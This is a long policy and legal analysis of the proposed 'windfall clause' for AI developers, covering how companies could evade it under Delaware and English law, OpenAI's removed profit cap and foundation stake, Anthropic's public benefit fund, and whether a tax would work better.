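The shareholder would probably be too late anyway. Delaware courts usually allow about three years to challenge a breach of directors' duties, counted from when the company signs. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, a shareholder sued in 1990 over a ten-year ship charter contract from 1986, and argued that each payment was a new wrong. The court disagreed, because payments under a valid contract are legal obligations. This fits the Delaware Supreme Court's later decision that the challenge in *Moelis* came too late.

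Shareholders who want to keep the money could also replace the board with directors who would break the contract, as a commenter on Bridge's post pointed out. Whether they profited would depend on what a court then awarded the distributor.

### Winning the case and recovering little

Bridge also wrote *England & Wales & Windfalls*, which warns of a "de facto absence of remedies" if a developer breaks its promise under English law. English law could matter even to American developers, because international contracts often use it.

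The problem is smallest when the company has already earned the windfall. English damages are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise, so a company that owed $488 billion and paid nothing should have to pay $488 billion. The commenter asked whether a court might instead award what the promise was worth at signing, which could be about $1 billion if a windfall was then unlikely. Bridge thought the future profits would count, since both sides obviously had them in mind.

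Now suppose the contract forbids the company to sell its AI to a firm that hasn't signed, and the company makes such a sale a year before the breakthrough. The distributor has lost only a chance of being paid. English courts can value a lost chance, but they treat it as worth nothing if it is "remote speculation".

If the distributor had a 30% chance of receiving $500 billion, its expected loss is $150 billion. A judge who put the chance at 1% would award $5 billion, and one who thought the idea far-fetched would award nothing. To prove the 30% figure, the distributor would need the company's technical records and internal messages, and would have to persuade a sceptical judge that one business might soon earn more than 1% of the world's output.

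To protect themselves, careful directors would record in the board's minutes that a windfall was very unlikely. The company's lawyers could later use those minutes as evidence that the distributor's loss was speculative.

The distributor would prefer specific performance, a court order to do what the contract requires. But English courts seldom grant it where money is an adequate substitute, and the clause is mostly a promise of money. They also won't grant it for a pure gift, even one made by deed, a formal document that makes a promise binding without anything in return. Nor will they force a company to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. A promise to issue a unique class of shares would have a better chance of being enforced this way, because the distributor couldn't buy those shares elsewhere.

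Economists call breaking a contract an "efficient breach" when paying damages costs less than keeping the contract. If a company owed $488 billion and had an even chance of losing in court, refusing to pay would cost it about $244 billion on average, plus comparatively small legal fees. Bridge believes a rational developer would usually take that gamble. That view seems too pessimistic about an open refusal to pay, because the distributor's chance of winning should be well above half and the company would also damage its standing with staff, customers and governments. The argument is more convincing about an early sale, which the company could present as ordinary business. Bridge was a law student at the time and recommended asking an experienced barrister.

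American courts have recently enforced a very large conditional promise. Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a medical robotics start-up, for $3.4 billion in 2019 and promised up to $2.35 billion more if Auris's products reached certain milestones. It also agreed to make commercially reasonable efforts to reach those milestones (Potter Anderson, *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*). The Court of Chancery found that Johnson & Johnson had broken that agreement and obtained the deal by fraud, and awarded Auris's former shareholders more than $1 billion. The Delaware Supreme Court largely upheld the award in January 2026 (Holmes, Halper and colleagues, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*).

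The Supreme Court reversed the part of the ruling about a milestone that depended on a particular route to regulatory approval, which became unavailable. The sellers argued that Johnson & Johnson should have tried another route, but the court held that the contract's text governed and that the implied duty of good faith could not fill the gap (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *M&A Earnouts, Risk Allocation, and Post-Closing Incentive Conflicts*, 2026). O'Keefe and colleagues list that duty among their protections against evasion of a windfall clause. After this decision, a distributor would be much safer if the clause expressly banned each form of evasion that its drafters could foresee.

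### Settling the damages in advance

The contract could reduce the problem of sceptical judges by having a panel of experts in AI, economics and law decide what the distributor had lost. English courts rarely overturn such decisions. But the company would want sceptics on the panel, and even impartial experts disagree widely about how fast AI will progress. The company would also know more about its own technology than the panel did, and could break the contract when it believed the panel was underestimating that technology.

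Another option is a "basis clause", in which both sides agree that a windfall is not remote speculation, so that the company can't argue the opposite in court. However, English courts refuse to enforce penalties. Under the test in *Cavendish v Makdessi*, which UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* summarises, a term is a penalty if it applies on a breach and imposes a detriment "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the other side. Bridge thinks a basis clause would probably count as a penalty, since it could cost the company billions for breaking a contract that might never have paid the distributor anything.

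That may overstate the danger. A basis clause wouldn't set the damages, and the distributor would still have to prove what its chance was worth. The court upheld the terms in *Cavendish*, although they were harsh too. SCL's *The Penalty Spot* notes that experienced lawyers had negotiated them for parties of equal bargaining power, and that the buyer had a legitimate interest in protecting the business's goodwill. There would be a reasonable argument for enforcing a windfall clause negotiated in the same way, although a court might find it harder to identify the legitimate interest of a body that had paid $1.

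The contract would also need to avoid describing a windfall as realistic and expected, because the directors would then struggle to tell shareholders that they had promised away only a remote possibility. It could instead describe the chance as small but having real value.

A newer English decision strengthens Bridge's concern. In *King Crude Carriers*, a dispute about second-hand tankers, the Supreme Court considered whether a debt falls due if the debtor wrongfully stops a condition for it from being met. Clifford Chance's *Supreme Court rules no deemed fulfilment of conditions precedent in English law* (2025) reports that the court refused to treat the condition as met, so the creditor can claim only damages, which may be less than the debt. If a company broke its contract to keep its profits below the threshold, the distributor would therefore again have to prove the value of a lost chance.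 Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, advises parties to add an express term that lets them claim the debt itself.

### Moving the profits or the technology

A signatory could try to avoid paying by booking the windfall in a subsidiary, parent or sister company. O'Keefe and colleagues propose binding the parent company and adding together the profits of everything it owns. A majority-owned subsidiary's earnings already appear in its parent's accounts, and courts can reverse some transfers made to cheat creditors.

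This works less well if the company breaks itself up. If a company earning 2% of gross world product split into two independent companies of equal size and gave its shareholders stock in both, the total bill would fall from about $264 billion to about $23 billion, even if the clause still bound both. To prevent this, the contract would have to keep adding their profits together after the split.

A company that owed money under a windfall clause could pay out its cash to shareholders first and have nothing left for the distributor. The dividends would not reduce what it owed, because the clause counts profit before the company distributes it. Delaware law lets a company pay dividends only out of its surplus, after allowing for what it owes, and English law allows them only out of profits.

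A company could also pay people in less obvious ways. The commenter on Bridge's post suggested that it could buy assets from its shareholders at inflated prices. Bridge thought this would be clear bad faith, since few shareholders own anything worth such sums. In a talk on the clause, O'Keefe worried more about companies that came to be run for insiders, with the benefits never reaching shareholders. A company could pay its executives and staff enormous bonuses, which would count as costs and so reduce its profit. Shareholders would normally object, but they would have less reason to under the clause, because part of each dollar saved would go to the distributor. At many AI companies, insiders also control the votes.

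O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a signatory gains nothing by selling its AI to a company that hasn't signed. In their example, the clause takes two-thirds of whatever the technology earns, and it would also take two-thirds of the sale price, which would count as profit. Shareholders would therefore lose from any sale below the technology's full value, and directors who agreed to such a sale would breach their duties.

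The argument works for a flat rate but fails under their own schedule, where the rate rises with profit. Suppose a company's AI is worth $1 trillion because it might one day earn a windfall, on which the company would owe about 10%. If the company keeps the AI, the distributor's claim is worth roughly $100 billion. If it sells the AI for $1 trillion, it makes that much in one-off profit and owes only 1% of the part above $126 billion, or about $8.7 billion. Ignoring tax, shareholders gain about $91 billion from the sale, so the directors' duties would favour selling.

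The company might not report a profit. In another of the commenter's examples, a large shareholder secretly believes that one business unit has a 30% chance of a windfall. The company sells the unit to a non-signatory for shares in that firm, then gives those shares to its own shareholders. To recover anything, the distributor would have to show what the unit was really worth on the day of the sale.

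The best protection is a ban on any sale or exclusive licence unless the buyer takes on the clause. *England & Wales & Windfalls* also suggests requiring the company to give a day's notice before it exchanges its intellectual property for shares, so that the distributor could ask for an injunction. The notice matters because software rights can change hands instantly, and a court may not take them back from a buyer who acted in good faith. Publicising the clause would make it harder for a buyer to claim not to have known about it.

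### Reinvesting the profits

O'Keefe and colleagues say little about a company that lawfully spends so much that it never reports a windfall. To calculate profit, accountants subtract spending on research, salaries and rented computing power from revenue. If the company builds its own data centre, they spread the cost over several years.

A company that would make a profit of $2 trillion in 2026 would owe about $159 billion. If it spent another $700 billion on research, its profit would fall to $1.3 trillion and its bill to about $19 billion. The distributor would receive $140 billion less, so it would in effect have paid a fifth of the cost of the research. In the top bracket, the distributor would pay half.

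This weakens the argument that the clause makes races safer. The clause lowers the value of winning, but once a company is earning windfall profits, it also makes further AI development cheaper relative to paying shareholders. A company still racing a rival would have even more reason to put its profits into more powerful AI. Ordinary corporate tax has a similar effect, and the clause would apply to any profits the research later produced. But a company that always had something better to invest in could postpone payment for decades.

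A ban on spending money to avoid the clause would be hard to enforce, because the company could nearly always give a good commercial reason for more research. Basing payments on market value would work better, since good investments make a company more valuable even if it reports no profit. A distributor that already owned shares would benefit from the reinvestment like any other shareholder.

### When the distributor lets the company off

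The two parties to a contract can normally agree to change or cancel it, so the promise holds only if the distributor insists on keeping it. If the company had chosen the distributor's board, the distributor might agree to easier terms every few years.

Honest managers could also make a bad deal. On the earlier assumptions, a 1% chance of the windfall payments in 2060 is worth about $1.1 billion today. If the company offered $2 billion to cancel the clause, managers with urgent causes to fund might reasonably accept. But the company would know its own prospects better than they did. If it privately believed it had a 20% chance of owing the money within ten years, it would be paying $2 billion to escape a $414 billion liability.

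The contract could require someone else's consent to any change. O'Keefe and colleagues propose a "contract plaintiff" who could sue a charity's managers, and that plaintiff could also have a veto over changes. So could other distributors or the other signatories. A veto for rival developers would be useful once one company had won, since the rivals would have little reason to release it from its promise. Before then, the developers might all agree to release one another. If the distributor were a trust for everyone alive, any beneficiary could challenge a careless release.

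O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest that the contract could allow a suitable tax to replace the clause, so that a company isn't charged twice. An independent body would decide whether a particular tax qualified. The company would have good reason to lobby for a mild tax and for friendly members on that body.

Competition law could give a developer another way out of its clause. *England & Wales & Windfalls* notes that a developer might welcome a ruling that its clause was void, because it could pay a fine and be permanently released. For a company that made $5 trillion of profit on $9 trillion of turnover, the maximum fine of 10% of turnover would be $900 billion, less than two years of payments under the clause at $488 billion a year. The government might cooperate if it wanted to tax the windfall itself.

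### A winner too powerful to sue

A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars under the clause would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might find unforeseen loopholes, defeat every lawsuit, or bribe and threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach and a good record of enforcing judgments, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor a stake in the company. The distributor could also have access to any AI that would give the company an advantage in court.

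These measures would help against a company that obeyed the law but could afford a much better legal team. Without them, the distributor might run out of money long before a trial ended. Access to the AI is the least reliable of them, because the company would have to give its best system to an opponent and could supply a weaker one without the distributor noticing. An independent party could hold a copy, but it would have to guard an extremely valuable and perhaps dangerous technology.

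If the company ignored a judgment, the distributor would need a government willing to enforce it. At least at first, the company would still have bank accounts, data centres and customers within that government's reach. But the government might not want to use its power. A US president might be reluctant to seize an American company's assets if most of the money would go abroad. The president might prefer to tax the company, or to leave it alone if the armed forces depended on its AI.

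In his talk, O'Keefe said that keeping such companies under the law was an unsolved problem that went well beyond the windfall clause. He suggested basing the clause in a country with a strong legal system and enough police to enforce it, but didn't expect the project to solve the problem. He also asked who inside a company may give orders to a very advanced AI, and whether developers could build AI that obeys the law whatever its operators tell it. If they could, a company that wanted to break its promise couldn't use its most capable system to do so.

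### Who can undo each kind of promise

A contract is only one way to make the commitment. The alternatives differ mainly in whose agreement the company would need to escape.

| Form of the promise | Who can cancel it | What the company could do alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract with a distributor | The company and the distributor together | Refuse to pay and risk damages, or keep its profits below the threshold |
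| Provision in the company's charter | The board and a majority of shareholder votes | Nothing formal, but the people who control it usually control the votes |
| Shares given to the distributor in advance | The distributor, by selling them or giving them back | Issue more shares, withhold dividends or move business elsewhere |
| Statute | The legislature | Lobby for repeal, use loopholes or move to another country |

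The charter provision is the weakest of these when founders hold most of the votes. Companies sometimes abandon such commitments, as OpenAI did when it removed the cap on its investors' returns. A contract can't be changed without an outsider's consent, but the company still holds the money until it has to pay. A statute avoids the difficulties over gifts and penalties, and the state enforces it, but a later legislature can repeal it by an ordinary vote. Legislatures can also interfere with the other three. The US Constitution bars individual states from passing laws that impair contracts, but the ban does not apply to Congress.

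Shares that the distributor already holds are probably the hardest to take back. When it signed, the company could give the distributor a special class of shares with no right to any money until profits passed the windfall threshold. Existing shareholders would have to consent, because they must approve changes to a Delaware company's charter, as Bridge notes. The contract would also have to stop the company from diluting the shares and the distributor from selling them cheaply before anyone knew what they were worth.

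## What became of the promises developers have already made?

No leading AI developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it capped what its investors could earn and promised the excess to a nonprofit, but it removed the cap in 2025. In exchange, the nonprofit received 26% of the company, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold. In October 2026, Anthropic put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund that it owns. Its board may raise that to about 15% if the share price reaches ten times its starting level, but it does not have to add any.

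### OpenAI's cap

By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. To raise the money, it announced a "capped-profit" company controlled by the original nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit each had agreed with the company in advance, and the nonprofit would own everything beyond those limits.

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so the promise, like a windfall clause, mattered only if the company did extraordinarily well. Above the caps, it was much stricter than the 2020 schedule, because the nonprofit would get all of each further dollar instead of 20 or 50 cents.

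OpenAI added some safeguards. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those directors could not vote on payouts to investors. Every investor signed a statement that the mission came first, even if they lost their entire stake. OpenAI also said it would merge with another developer that shared its values, and pay investors nothing if necessary, to avoid a race that left too little time for safety. But OpenAI warned in the same announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

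The terms soon became harder to follow. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps, which OpenAI expected to be lower. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, an online explanation of the terms, the company negotiated a cap with each later investor, and Altman apparently said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". Lower caps can leave more for the nonprofit. An investor who puts in $1 billion can take out at most $9 billion under a cap of nine times, but up to $100 billion under a cap of 100 times.

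A later change favoured investors. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would reach about 620 times after ten years, and a stake that grew more slowly would fall further below the cap every year.

The cap was probably starting to matter when OpenAI removed it. If the first investors bought in when the company was worth $3 billion, they would have made 100 times their money once it was worth $300 billion, ignoring the effect of later share sales. By October 2025, OpenAI was worth about $500 billion.

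### What the nonprofit got in exchange

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which removed the limit on shareholders' returns. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the new ownership. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, which Fortune (2025) valued at around $135 billion, and employees and other investors held the rest.

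The chair of OpenAI's board, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now had a "direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The nonprofit planned to start with $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against AI's risks. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had previously held most of the rights to OpenAI's profits.

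Whether the exchange was good depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors and employees had put in $100 billion, with returns capped at an average of ten times that amount, or $1 trillion in total, and the nonprofit received nothing until they had been paid in full. These are round numbers for illustration, since OpenAI negotiated the real caps privately. The table shows what the nonprofit would get if the company paid out its whole value.

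| Value of OpenAI | Under the original caps | If the caps had risen 20% a year for ten years | With a 26% stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | Nothing | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $3.8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $13.8 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

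The nonprofit does better with the 26% stake than under the original caps as long as the company is worth less than about $1.35 trillion. Above that it does worse, and at $10 trillion it gets $6.4 trillion less. The exchange did the reverse of what a windfall clause does, by giving the nonprofit a share of ordinary success in return for most of an extreme windfall.

Taylor and Mowshowitz could both be right about the facts, because a right to the excess is valuable even before there is any excess. Suppose OpenAI will eventually be worth either $500 billion or $10 trillion. If we ignore the warrant and any delay in payment, the original right was worth more than the new stake if the chance of $10 trillion was above about 2%. If the caps had first risen for ten years, that chance would have to be above about 10% for the right to be worth more. After fifteen years, the caps would total $15.4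 trillion, and the right would give the nonprofit nothing from a $10 trillion company. So the 2023 rule change that let the caps rise could have cost the nonprofit as much as the restructuring, though it attracted much less attention.

### The warrant

The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to buy shares at a set price. It pays off if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after fifteen years, which would require growth of about 17% a year. The further the price is above that level, the more shares the foundation gets.

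As Mowshowitz noted, OpenAI did not announce how many shares the warrant covers. Suppose it covers shares equal to 10% of the company and lets the foundation buy them at ten times the 2025 price. If the share price were exactly ten times its 2025 level, the warrant would be worth nothing. At twenty times, the foundation could buy each share for half its value, or take half the shares without paying. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion at that point, the warrant would raise the foundation's holding from $2.6 trillion to about $2.9 trillion, far below the $9 trillion in the original example.

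Under the announced terms, the warrant would pay nothing if the share price rose thirtyfold in ten years and then fell back to eight times its starting level. The 26% stake will also shrink each time OpenAI sells new shares. If OpenAI sold a tenth as many shares as already exist, the stake would fall to 23.6%.

### Who agreed to remove the cap?

The body entitled to OpenAI's excess profits gave up its right to them, so OpenAI did not break its promise by keeping money it owed, the risk discussed in the last section. OpenAI says that the board approved the terms unanimously and that independent financial advisers took part.

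But seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, the company from which they decide what the foundation should demand. The exception is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee. OpenAI said that a second director would leave the company's board within a year. An outside distributor with its own board would have had more reason to insist on the original terms or ask for a higher price.

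The nonprofit could not settle the matter alone, because state attorneys general supervise charities. Taylor wrote that OpenAI had talked to the attorneys general of Delaware and California for nearly a year and made several changes as a result. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the agreements include safety commitments, such as a nonprofit veto over new model releases. Delaware's terms also require the company's directors to disregard shareholders' returns when making decisions about safety and security.

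The foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. This gives it power over how OpenAI develops its AI, which a windfall clause would not, but it did not restore the nonprofit's claim to all profits above the caps.

Musk's lawsuit has not restored the cap either. The case was at trial in May 2026. In October Pollard and Grantham-Philips still described OpenAI as a public benefit corporation under the foundation's control, and the company was planning to sell shares to the public in 2027. Musk was also badly placed to defend the cap. He had left the board in February 2018, a year before OpenAI introduced it, and he complained that OpenAI had abandoned the charitable mission he had helped to fund. Unlike Musk, a distributor with a contract could have demanded what the contract promised.

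### Anthropic's fund

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026, eight days before it filed the papers for its share sale. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board could add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. Technology companies often give their executives more shares as the company grows, and Anthropic described the fund as directing that kind of award to the public.

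The announcement suggests that the fund might make large donations to existing nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups, such as workers who lose out to AI. None of the fund's shares may go towards lobbying or political donations.

The later filing is more precise. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares the two documents, quotes the filing as saying that Anthropic has already contributed the shares, which equal 5% of all shares and rights to shares on 30 June. The baseline is Anthropic's IPO price, which turned out to be $83.

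The filing does not mention a stockholder vote. Shareholders in a private company can usually approve a decision in writing without a meeting, so they may have approved this one in the eight days between the documents. Or the company may have decided it did not need their approval.

The fund's 5% stake in Anthropic has already shrunk slightly. The company's public offering sold 1.127 billion shares, including some from existing holders (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes a further private sale of $26 billion to seven technology companies. If nothing else changed the number of shares, the fund now holds about 4.6% of the company.

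### Fifteen percent or forty-one?

The announcement's phrase "every 50% increase" can be read in two ways, which would give very different results if, for example, Anthropic's share price reached ten times the baseline.

If each step starts from the baseline, the fund gets another 2% whenever the price rises by half of $83. A rise from one to ten times the baseline contains 18 such steps:

5% + 18 × 2% = 41%

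If the steps compound, each one starts from the previous milestone, so the price has to reach 1.5 times the baseline, then 2.25 times, then about 3.4 times. The fifth milestone is at 7.6 times and the sixth at 11.4 times, so a tenfold rise passes only five:

5% + 5 × 2% = 15%

The filing allows the extra shares each time the price rises 50% "above the prior share price milestone", so the steps compound and the answer is 15%. Oreskovic reported a $1.5 trillion valuation in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026). At ten times that valuation, the difference between the two readings would be worth $3.9 trillion.

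| Share price | Approximate value of Anthropic | Most the fund could hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $83 (baseline) | $1.5 trillion | 5% |
| $124.50 | $2.3 trillion | 7% |
| $186.75 | $3.4 trillion | 9% |
| $280.13 | $5.1 trillion | 11% |
| $420.19 | $7.6 trillion | 13% |
| $630.28 | $11.4 trillion | 15% |
| $945.42 | $17.1 trillion | 17% |

These percentages are slightly too high, because Anthropic would create new shares at each step, diluting the fund's earlier ones. After five steps the fund would hold a little under 14%.

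The share price has to close above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and its average over the ten days before Anthropic issues the shares has to be above the milestone too, so a brief spike would not be enough. Price rises caused by inflation would count, though. At 3% a year, inflation raises prices by 56% in fifteen years, so Anthropic could pass the first milestone without becoming any more valuable in real terms.

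The stake grows slowly compared with the company. For it to reach 50%, the share price would have to pass 23 milestones, rising to more than 11,000 times its starting level. A windfall clause is supposed to take a much larger share of extreme profits than of moderate ones, and Anthropic's steps do this only weakly. The board could also issue nothing without breaking a promise, because under the filing it "may, in its discretion" issue "up to" 2% at each milestone.

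### Who controls the fund?

Anthropic owns the fund outright. According to the terms that Token Runner quotes, the board will decide where the money goes until it approves a way of governing the fund. In October, the company promised to publish more about the governance in the coming months.

According to Zinner, the founders hold a majority of the vote for only three of that board's seven seats, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so most of the directors who control the fund answer to people who would not profit from keeping the money in the company. This gives some protection against the kind of executive-run fund that Larks feared, but it may not be enough. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

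Anthropic has not yet given anything away, because one of its subsidiaries still holds the fund's shares. The shares are legally outstanding, but Anthropic's accountants do not count them as outstanding while the subsidiary holds them. Existing shareholders will bear the cost only when the fund sells its shares to outsiders or gives them away, which the filing allows it to do.

An outside recipient, such as a charity, might also gain a little voting power in the company. The fund holds Class N shares, which generally carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) provides that these shares generally become ordinary voting shares when their holder transfers them to an unaffiliated party. The founders' special share would still outvote all the ordinary shares combined.

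### Why Anthropic did not set up a charity

The fund is a limited liability company (LLC), not a tax-exempt charity. Anthropic says it chose this form "to give adjustability between different forms of giving". Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that an LLC can make payouts to individuals that a charity could not. This is a substantial reason to choose an LLC, because Anthropic might want to send money directly to people if AI put large numbers of them out of work.

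The LLC also frees Anthropic from rules that would have made the promise more credible. An American private foundation has to distribute at least 5% of its endowment each year, which would be $3.7 billion based on the $74 billion value of the fund's shares in late November. The LLC is allowed to distribute nothing, and it has to disclose less than a foundation does. In exchange, its tax treatment is less favorable, since Anthropic can claim a deduction only after the shares reach a public charity.

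Mittendorf told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement was closer to a plan for the future than "an act now". He thought payments outside traditional charity would fall into a "gray area", because it would be less clear how the public benefited. Phil Buchanan welcomed the commitment but warned Anthropic against the "arrogance" of earlier technology magnates who assumed success in business had made them wise about giving. He recommended supporting effective nonprofits that already exist.

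Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, said one advantage of the timing was that investors would "know what they're buying". That makes it easier for Anthropic to give the shares away later, because buyers have already had a chance to allow for the cost. The reason for signing a windfall clause in advance is similar.

Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group, had made a broader objection in June. In *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026), DeVaan doubted that any AI company would willingly set aside enough for everyone its technology affects. DeVaan argued that the public should decide what such companies owe: "The fox can't guard the henhouse." A binding contract would answer only part of this objection, because the company would still have chosen how much to promise.

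### Personal pledges

Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. Only 5 percentage points of that come from the new fund. The rest comes from pledges by the founders and employees and from shares the company adds to match employees' gifts. Anthropic does not publish a breakdown, but if the seven founders own about 14% of the company and give away 80% of that, their pledges make up about 11 percentage points, leaving about 4 for the employees and the matching programme. The matching programme cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025.

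The founders' pledge is therefore more than twice as large as the fund, but each founder can revoke it and choose which causes benefit. No outside body has a right to the money. The pledges date from the company's founding, when the shares were worth very little, so they are an example of a promise that involved little money when it was made and an enormous amount later.

Musk's pledge is less definite. In October 2026, a day after Anthropic's announcement, he promised to donate some of his SpaceX shares, and he has talked of giving a share to every American child. So far he has only stated an intention, but anyone who received a share would own it and could keep it even if Musk changed his mind.

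### How the promises compare with a windfall clause

| Promise | What triggers it | Who receives the money | What binds the company | Who can change the terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windfall clause, as proposed in 2020 | Yearly profit above 0.1% of gross world product | An outside distributor | A contract | The company and the distributor together |
| OpenAI's cap, 2019 to 2025 | Investors reaching their individual caps | The nonprofit that controls OpenAI | Agreements with investors | The company, the nonprofit and the investors, under the eye of state officials |
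| OpenAI Foundation's shares | Nothing further, since it already owns them | The same nonprofit | Ownership | The foundation, if it sells or gives up shares |
| OpenAI Foundation's warrant | A share price more than ten times higher after 15 years | The same nonprofit | A contract | The company and the foundation together |
| Anthropic's first 5% | Nothing further, since the fund already holds the shares | A subsidiary of Anthropic | Very little until the shares leave the subsidiary | Anthropic's board |
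| Anthropic's later 2% steps | A share price 50% above the last milestone | The same subsidiary | Nothing, since the board has discretion | Anthropic's board |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | The founders' own decisions | Causes the founders choose | Nothing | Each founder |

Only the windfall clause measures success against the world economy. The others depend on share prices or investors' returns, so they can pay out long before anyone earns a windfall. Suppose OpenAI's share price rose tenfold, making the company worth $5 trillion, and investors valued it at 20 times its yearly profit. Its profit would then be $250 billion a year, about 0.2% of gross world product. It would owe $1.2 billion under the 2020 schedule, while the foundation's 26% share of the profit would be $65 billion.

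Ignoring tax, the foundation's stake entitles it to more of OpenAI's profits than the 2020 schedule would require the company to share, until those profits reach about 13% of gross world product, or $16.8 trillion a year. If Anthropic's fund grew to 15%, its share would exceed the schedule's requirement until profits reached about $4.8 trillion a year. Shares do not produce cash until the company pays dividends or the holder sells, but these are still very large commitments by the standards of the original proposal.

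These promises would do less to make a race safer, because OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen separate recipients and neither is fully independent. Even if two developers each gave 26% of the prize to a separate, independent fund, the risk of disaster in the earlier race example would fall only from 22.9% to 21.8%.

### Has anyone signed?

In 2023 Larks knew of no company that had both promised to share a windfall and set up a legally binding trust to receive it. The plans that Pollard and Grantham-Philips described in October 2026, including OpenAI's suggestion of a national wealth fund, do not include such a trust either. None of the developers behind those plans has announced a contract entitling an outside distributor to a rising share of its profits as they grow large relative to the world economy.

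Cost alone does not explain this, since Anthropic has set aside far more than an early windfall clause would have cost it. But it has kept the freedom to decide who gets the money and whether to add more. OpenAI gave up more freedom, because its foundation is a charity that already owns its shares in the company. However, most of the foundation's directors also help run the company.

Anthropic could bring its fund closer to a windfall clause without writing a new plan. Its board could transfer the existing shares to an independent distributor and sign a contract to issue the further 2% at each milestone. The distributor could then sue if the company withheld the shares. The board would also do well to settle the size of those steps before the company's value rises much further, because issuing 2% of the company costs $30 billion at today's baseline and would cost $300 billion at ten times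 that value.

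## Would a tax or a public fund do the job better?

A tax on extreme profits would bind companies that never agreed to share anything, and a government could probably collect it more easily than a distributor could win a lawsuit. But a national tax would mostly benefit the taxing country's citizens and do little to slow a race between companies in different countries. In 2026 OpenAI, Senator Bernie Sanders and members of the Trump administration each suggested giving the American public shares in AI companies. None of these ideas has become law. The companies' proposals seem to have helped Sanders make his case, though they also gave the industry a much cheaper alternative to offer.

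### A tax and a clause compared

If the United States turned the 2020 schedule into a tax, every American company with large enough profits would owe it, including a chipmaker like Nvidia that might never sign a clause meant for AI developers. A foreign rival would owe nothing on profits it made outside the United States. A windfall clause could bind American, British and Chinese developers on the same terms, but only if each signed.

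In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues thought a clause would be easier to start than a tax, because they saw no realistic prospect of governments enforcing a tax on AI profits and sharing the money worldwide. That prospect still seems unrealistic. But although a clause needs no legislature's approval, no leading developer appears to have signed one in the six years since.

Elected governments would decide how to spend the proceeds of a tax. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this is often more legitimate than leaving the decision to a private body, and that companies might comply better with a tax because states have more power to enforce it. In the clause's favour, they argue that the best charities do more good per dollar than governments, which often fund domestic projects even when foreign ones are more cost-effective. If governments would spend the money better, the distributor could pass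 it on to them. This would address the concern about waste but not the one about legitimacy, because the distributor would still choose which governments to pay.

If the American government collected the $488 billion from the 2020 report's example and divided it among 350 million Americans, each would get about $1,400, compared with $49 each if a distributor divided it among ten billion people. American voters would therefore have a reason to prefer the tax. People in countries without a successful AI company would get nothing from a tax unless their own governments found a way to tax the winning company, which O'Keefe and colleagues expect many would fail to do.

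A legislature can repeal a tax by an ordinary vote, but a company needs the distributor's consent to cancel a windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about the period after a company has made its windfall, when it would have enormous resources to lobby against any new tax. Campaigners raised a similar concern on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. One warned in Common Dreams' *If Not Taxed, Extreme Wealth From AI IPOs Will 'Enshrine Billionaire Insiders'* (2026) that AI money "will have billions more to shape the rules".

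The argument that a winner could lobby its way out of any tax weakens another part of the case for the clause. Companies are supposed to sign partly because an angry public might otherwise tax them heavily or seize their assets. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this tension in a footnote. They reply that nobody can predict which side would prevail, and that an earlier agreement could save the resources a fight would waste. That is a fair reply, but a tax passed before there was a winner would also avoid the fight.

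### What a tax would do to the race

In the two-developer race from earlier sections, a tax on both companies would work like a clause that both had signed, except that neither could block it by refusing to sign. A tax of half the prize would cut the risk of disaster from 22.9% to 13.2% if the companies valued the public spending as much as they valued the donations in that example, and to 15.7% if they valued it only as much as a rival's victory. Companies that saw no value in the spending would race as before, unless they had existing businesses to protect.

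The companies would also have to believe that the tax would last. If they saw an even chance of its repeal before it took any money, a 50% tax would influence them only as much as a 25% tax they were sure would last, and the risk would be 18.4%.

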